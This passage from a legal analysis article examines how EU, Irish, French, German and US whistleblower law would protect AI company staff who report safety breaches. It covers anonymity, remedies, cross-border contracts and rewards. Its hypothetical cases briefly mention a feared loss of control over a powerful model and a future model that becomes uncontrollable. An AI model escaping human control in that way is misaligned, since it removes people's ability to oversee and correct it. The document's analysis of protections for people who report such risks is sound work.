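If an employee learns that a model's medical advice could seriously injure about 20 people, but the company has broken no rule, the Grassley bill would probably protect a report. SB 53 would not, because the harm is too small. The Directive would protect the report only if the employee reasonably believed that there was a breach. Loss of control over a powerful model, which the researcher in Dublin fears, could easily pass SB 53's threshold, but a general fear about the next model may not be "specific" enough even for the Grassley bill. He would need test results or some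 other concrete evidence.

The EU's approach lets a worker check a concern against a written rule before taking the risk of reporting it. This helps less when the rule is as open as Article 55, under which a court would already have to judge whether a company has dealt adequately with a danger. Extending the Directive to reports of a "substantial and specific" danger would therefore be a smaller change for AI companies than it first appears.

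### Telling a private evaluator

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

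The public dispute is not about EU law, and this section does not assume that EU law governed those jobs. But staff in Europe also talk to outside evaluators. If the engineer in Dublin had taken her evidence about the unguarded weights to a private evaluator instead of the AI Office, the Directive probably would not have protected her, even though the breach and the evidence were the same.

The Directive covers reports inside the company, reports to public authorities and disclosures to the public. A confidential conversation with a private evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. It could count as an internal report if the company had appointed the evaluator to run its reporting channel, which the Directive allows, but hiring a firm to test models does not give it that role. Someone at the evaluator who helped an employee prepare a report to the AI Office might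 qualify for protection as a helper, but that would not make the employee's conversation with the evaluator a report.

If her job included briefing the evaluator, she could also argue that the company had authorised the disclosure, and the case would depend on her contract and the company's instructions. The EU's trade secrets directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, and does not limit whom they may tell. The directive would help her if the company sued over its secrets, but it does not forbid the company to dismiss her.

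If she had also reported the weights to the AI Office, the company could not lawfully dismiss her for that report. Once she showed that she had made the report and then lost her job, the company would have to prove that it dismissed her for talking to the evaluator and that this justified the dismissal.

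## How well would the protection hold for a lab employee in Europe?

The engineer in Dublin would take her case to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes, and could appeal to the Irish courts. The AI Office could fine the company over the unguarded weights, but it cannot reverse her dismissal. What she recovers, and how soon, depends on how well Ireland has carried out the Whistleblowing Directive.

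Most member states were late to write the Directive into national law. Only four met the December 2021 deadline, according to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026), an article for the Whistleblowing International Network, which links groups that support whistleblowers. All 27 now have a law. In July 2024 the Commission reviewed these laws and found that they covered the Directive's main provisions, but often badly. The weak areas it identified included the range of breaches that people can report and the protection against retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch.

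The Commission has sued several states for implementing the Whistleblower Directive late. By April 2026 it had not sued any state over the content of its law, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). But Nowers reports that Ireland and four other states have already amended their laws, in several cases because of the Commission's feedback or conditions attached to EU funding.

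Article 27 of the Directive also required the Commission to publish a full evaluation by 17 December 2025. *A Critical Moment for Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting answers to its questionnaire in April 2026. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, said in June that the evaluation was still under way, and Nowers expected it by the end of the year. NEIWA (2026), a network of national whistleblowing authorities, wants the Directive to cover areas beyond its present list and to protect better against indirect retaliation. Some campaigners are wary of reopening the text because the EU is trying to cut administrative burdens and could weaken the law instead.

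### Good definitions, weak remedies

In April 2026, WIN and an American nonprofit scored all 27 national laws against 20 standards of good practice, in a study announced in Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026). The average was 14.2 out of 20, and no country scored above 18. According to Nowers, compliance was 94% on who qualifies for protection and 89% on banning gag orders, but non-compliance was 50% on full compensation and 44% on interim relief while a case is running.

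Protection for people who report problems as part of their job scored lowest, at 15% compliance. This matters at an AI company because finding dangerous flaws is the safety staff's daily work. The Directive does not exclude them from protection, but an employer could argue that a safety researcher's memo about a failed test was ordinary work and not a report. It is therefore worth stating in the memo that it reports a suspected breach of the AI Act.

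Both organisations campaign for stronger laws, and their standards go beyond what the Directive requires, so a low score does not always mean a state has broken EU law. Transparency International instead used court cases and the experience of national experts, and reached similar conclusions. It found that reinstatement is rare, that compensation is often slow or capped, and that many laws copy the Directive's reversed burden of proof without making it work in court. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million.

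A third project, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers and judges, in six countries. It found that employers rarely retaliate with a simple dismissal and more often isolate or discredit the person, which is harder to prove. Even people who win can lose money overall, because their legal fees are often higher than what courts award. Luxembourg did much better than the other five countries, with 60% of respondents there feeling protected from retaliation. With so few whistleblowers interviewed, that figure may rest on a handful of people, but it suggests that the Directive can work.

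### Ireland, France and Germany

Germany has done the most to prepare for the AI Act. Its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) adds breaches of the AI Act to the violations covered by the country's whistleblower law. It took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before Article 87 began to apply. An employee in Berlin therefore does not have to argue about whether the whistleblower law covers such breaches.

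External reports in Germany go to an office at the Federal Office of Justice, which can forward them. The new law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the central office for complaints about the AI Act, but a complaint there is not the same as a whistleblower report. Under German law, reporting offices should handle anonymous reports but don't have to provide an anonymous channel. An employer that retaliates must pay for the resulting loss, but an applicant rejected in retaliation cannot demand the job. Whistleblowing Monitor notes concern about a German ruling that limits protection for external reports.

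France did not need a special amendment. According to Transparency International France's *Contribution a la consultation du CESE* (2026), the French law of March 2022 goes further than the Directive and keeps a broad definition of a whistleblower, which includes people with no working relationship to the organisation. The definition covers threats to the general interest as well as violations of EU law. A researcher who fears that his company's next model will be uncontrollable, but cannot name a rule the company has broken, would therefore be better protected in France than under the Directive alone.

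In France, the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority, receives reports and directs them to the right body. It saw a sharp rise in cases in 2024 and 2025, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Report on France's Whistleblowing Protection in 2024-2025*. A retaliatory dismissal is void under French law, so the employee can ask for the job back, and a judge can order the employer to advance money for legal costs. Such an advance partly addresses VoiceGuard's complaint about people who cannot afford to wait for a judgment.

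The law is less clear in Ireland, where the Protected Disclosures Act has a schedule of EU laws whose breach a worker may report. The government added the Digital Markets Act to the schedule by regulation when that act came in (Whistleblowing Monitor, *Scope of whistleblowing law reformed*), but it does not appear to have added the AI Act. Ireland passed a separate law in 2026 to enforce the AI Act. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) calls this law "a technical implementing measure". Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, list the acts that the bill proposed to amend, and the Protected Disclosures Act is not among them.

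The engineer's employer might try to exploit this omission, but would probably fail. The Irish act separately protects reports that someone has failed to comply with a legal obligation, and the AI Act's security duty is such an obligation. The Irish act also protects reports of danger to any individual's health or safety, which could help the researcher if he has evidence that such harm is likely. An Irish court would have to interpret the Irish act in line with Article 87 as far as its wording allows.

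The gap in reporting channels is more of an inconvenience. The Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) updated the government's list of prescribed persons in June 2026. It adds the heads of authorities for gambling, retirement savings and the maritime area, but none for AI. The engineer's Irish report should therefore go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. Irish authorities may decide whether to follow up an anonymous report, so the AI Office's tool is the better choice if she wants to stay anonymous.

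Ireland's remedies are fairly strong. An employee dismissed for a protected disclosure can receive up to five years' pay, and can apply to the Circuit Court for interim relief, which may keep her salary coming until the case ends. She normally has only 21 days from the dismissal to apply for that relief, so she needs a lawyer quickly.

### A contract from one country and a desk in another

AI companies often employ people across borders, and the two guides for insiders differ on which of these employees the Directive protects. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says it protects people "whose contracts are governed under EU law". Koivula and Koch say it covers people in the EU on non-EU contracts, as well as people outside the EU on EU contracts.

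The EU's Rome I Regulation determines which country's law governs a contract. Under Article 8, if the employer and employee have not chosen a law, the law of the country where the employee habitually works normally governs the employment contract. They may choose a different law, but the employee keeps any protections that cannot be waived under the law that would otherwise apply.

An employee who lives and works in Paris has French whistleblower protection even if her contract chooses Californian law, because she habitually works in France and cannot sign that protection away. Koivula and Koch are right about her case, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's wording could wrongly discourage her. She can also sue in France, even if her employer is American. But if the company has only sent her to Paris for six months and expects her back in San Francisco, her habitual workplace is still California,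 and her position is much weaker.

An employee in San Francisco on a Californian contract has no EU protection from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech points out. If her contract is instead with an Irish subsidiary and specifies Irish law, she could sue the subsidiary in Ireland. But an Irish tribunal could decide that the Protected Disclosures Act does not cover a job done entirely in California, so Koivula and Koch are too confident when they say that she is covered. A Californian court would not apply the Rome I Regulation at all.

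Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Directive does not apply in the UK. British law separately protects whistleblowers who report breaches of legal obligations, including those under foreign law, so a report that a company has broken the AI Act can qualify. But the AI Office is not on the list of mostly British regulators to which employees can report on fairly easy terms. Someone who reports to the AI Office would have to meet stricter conditions, including that it was reasonable to make the report in all the circumstances. A London employee should get legal advice before using the tool, or use it anonymously.

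### When only six people know

Anonymity is harder to keep than the tool's design might suggest. Suppose only six people at the engineer's company knew that contractors could copy the weights, and only she had complained about it in a meeting. If the AI Office asks about contractor access two weeks later, the company could suspect her without seeing her report.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. In its model, a regulator receives confidential reports and repeatedly chooses which organisation to audit. The organisation can see the audits but not the reports. If the regulator makes some of its choices at random, an audit no longer proves that anyone reported, so each employee can plausibly deny having done so.

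The measure of protection is δ (delta), the most that adding one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. Watching the audits improves the company's chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2, which is five percentage points when δ is 0.1.

This also limits the effect of each report. If one report can change the probabilities by only 0.1, the engineer's report can raise the chance of an audit at her company by only ten percentage points. Richter and Kusner also prove that the obvious method, in which the regulator sometimes ignores the reports and picks at random, is barely better than always picking at random. With ten companies and the same δ, it would choose the most-reported company at most one time in five. Their own method, which adds random noise to a running count of reports, works much better, but only once one company has many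 more reports than the others.

A regulator may receive only one serious report a year from inside an AI company, made by one of the few people able to make it. To give that person strong deniability, the regulator would have to ignore the report most of the time, which would defeat her purpose in taking the risk. The model also covers only the regulator's choice of company, not the questions it asks there. If it asked about contractors' access to weights, for example, the company could still narrow the source down to the six people who knew.

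The AI Office could protect her better by sending a general questionnaire to all providers, and it would not have to ignore her report. She can help by using the tool's inbox to tell the Office how many people knew and which details would identify her.

### Shares, references and a small field

Suppose the engineer earned €150,000 a year and would have received shares worth €600,000 over the next three years if she had stayed. She finds another job after six months. Her lost salary is €75,000, and the shares are worth eight times as much.

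Full compensation under the Directive should include the shares, but the company may argue that they are not pay, that they came from its American parent under a separate agreement, or that nobody can say what they will be worth. If the tribunal accepts any of these arguments, she could win her case and still lose most of the money. She should ask for the shares from the start and keep copies of the grant documents, since she may lose access to them after her dismissal.

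A bad reference is a little easier to challenge, because the Directive lists it as a form of retaliation. Many employers avoid that claim by confirming only the dates of employment. In a small field, a former manager's silence can do as much damage as criticism, and it leaves the employee nothing to show a court.

Blacklisting is the hardest form of retaliation to prove. If three other AI companies reject the engineer, she may never learn whether they had heard about her report. The presumption of retaliation helps her make a case, but each company can say it found a better candidate, and she would need a message or a witness to prove otherwise.

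### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives some evidence of what tends to happen to whistleblowers. It uses a random sample of 30 cases, from 1978 to 2020 and across 15 industries, drawn from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. For each case, Beri and Baker used news reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including the person's motives and what happened afterwards. They gave a range where they lacked information.

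Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and 20–30% lost their jobs unfairly. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%, made little difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. The Directive lets staff go straight to an authority, which fits this pattern.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it, although two later lost it. Beri and Baker warn against concluding that people do not want anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous enough to appear on such lists.

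The researchers acknowledge other limits in their sample. It is small, 73% of the cases are American, and it includes only people whose reports had some effect. It leaves out anyone who reported a problem quietly, kept the job and never spoke to a journalist, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower. It also leaves out people who were too frightened to report at all.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have enough staff and offer rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting and good advice. The EU offers protection from retaliation and anonymous reporting, at least formally, but has few staff for the work. The SEC's whistleblower programme in the US is a cautionary example, with 30 to 50 people handling tens of thousands of tips a year. The AI Office will probably receive far fewer tips, but each could take specialists weeks to check.

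At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the study had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many had feared retaliation. A few visible cases of the AI Office acting on inside information might therefore encourage staff as much as better legal protection would.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed insiders at leading AI companies in 2025, before the tool opened. One of the two insiders quoted in its announcement of the tool wanted a channel where "sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". The announcement doesn't say how many people were surveyed, so it's unclear how common this view was. The tool fully meets that wish only for staff who report a breach under an EU country's law.

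### Should the EU pay whistleblowers?

The AI Office doesn't pay whistleblowers, whereas the SEC pays them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. If the AI Office fined a company with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum 3%, the fine would be €600 million, and a 10% reward would be €60 million, more than enough to cover the engineer's lost shares.

Beri and Baker favour rewards, and suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more than the percentage the SEC pays because they give up lucrative careers. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. Money seems to have motivated only 27% of the people in their sample, while at least 87% had a moral motive. But only four people in the sample had used a legal route that could have paid them, and the people a reward might have persuaded would mostly be among those who stayed silent.

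One objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the authority rejects them. This is fair, but rejecting them takes time, and the AI Office has little to spare. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Another objection is that payment may weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, and experiments on this have had conflicting results. French law is also an obstacle because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports without direct financial reward.

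The better objection to rewards is that they depend on a fine, which may come years later or never. Someone who warns the AI Office in time for the company to fix a problem may receive nothing, although the public should want that kind of report most. VoiceGuard proposes state support for legal and living costs while a case is running. The Directive already allows such support, and Belgium helps whistleblowers with legal costs. The EU would do better to start with this support and consider rewards once the AI Office has enough staff to handle the extra reports.

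### Where to get advice first

The Directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available. The quality varies, but staff in the three countries have somewhere to go:

- **Ireland:** Transparency International Ireland runs a free helpline and a legal advice centre. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner can also help someone work out, before they report, whether their disclosure would qualify for protection.
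- **France:** The Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a coalition of 30 organisations, offers legal, psychological and financial support. The Défenseur des droits also supports whistleblowers.
- **Germany:** Whistleblower-Netzwerk gives legal advice and psychological support, and the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice advises people before they report.

These organisations know employment law better than they know AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask experts whether a concern is serious without revealing confidential information. Psst, another nonprofit service, stores encrypted information and can wait to contact the person until others raise similar concerns. That would suit the engineer if she fears being the only one of the six to speak, but the weights could still be copied while she waited.

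Koivula and Koch advise people to seek legal advice before reporting and to report from a personal device and email address, because employers may monitor work devices and accounts. They also suggest photographing evidence on a work screen with a personal phone instead of taking a screenshot, which the company might detect. The engineer should photograph only what shows the breach.
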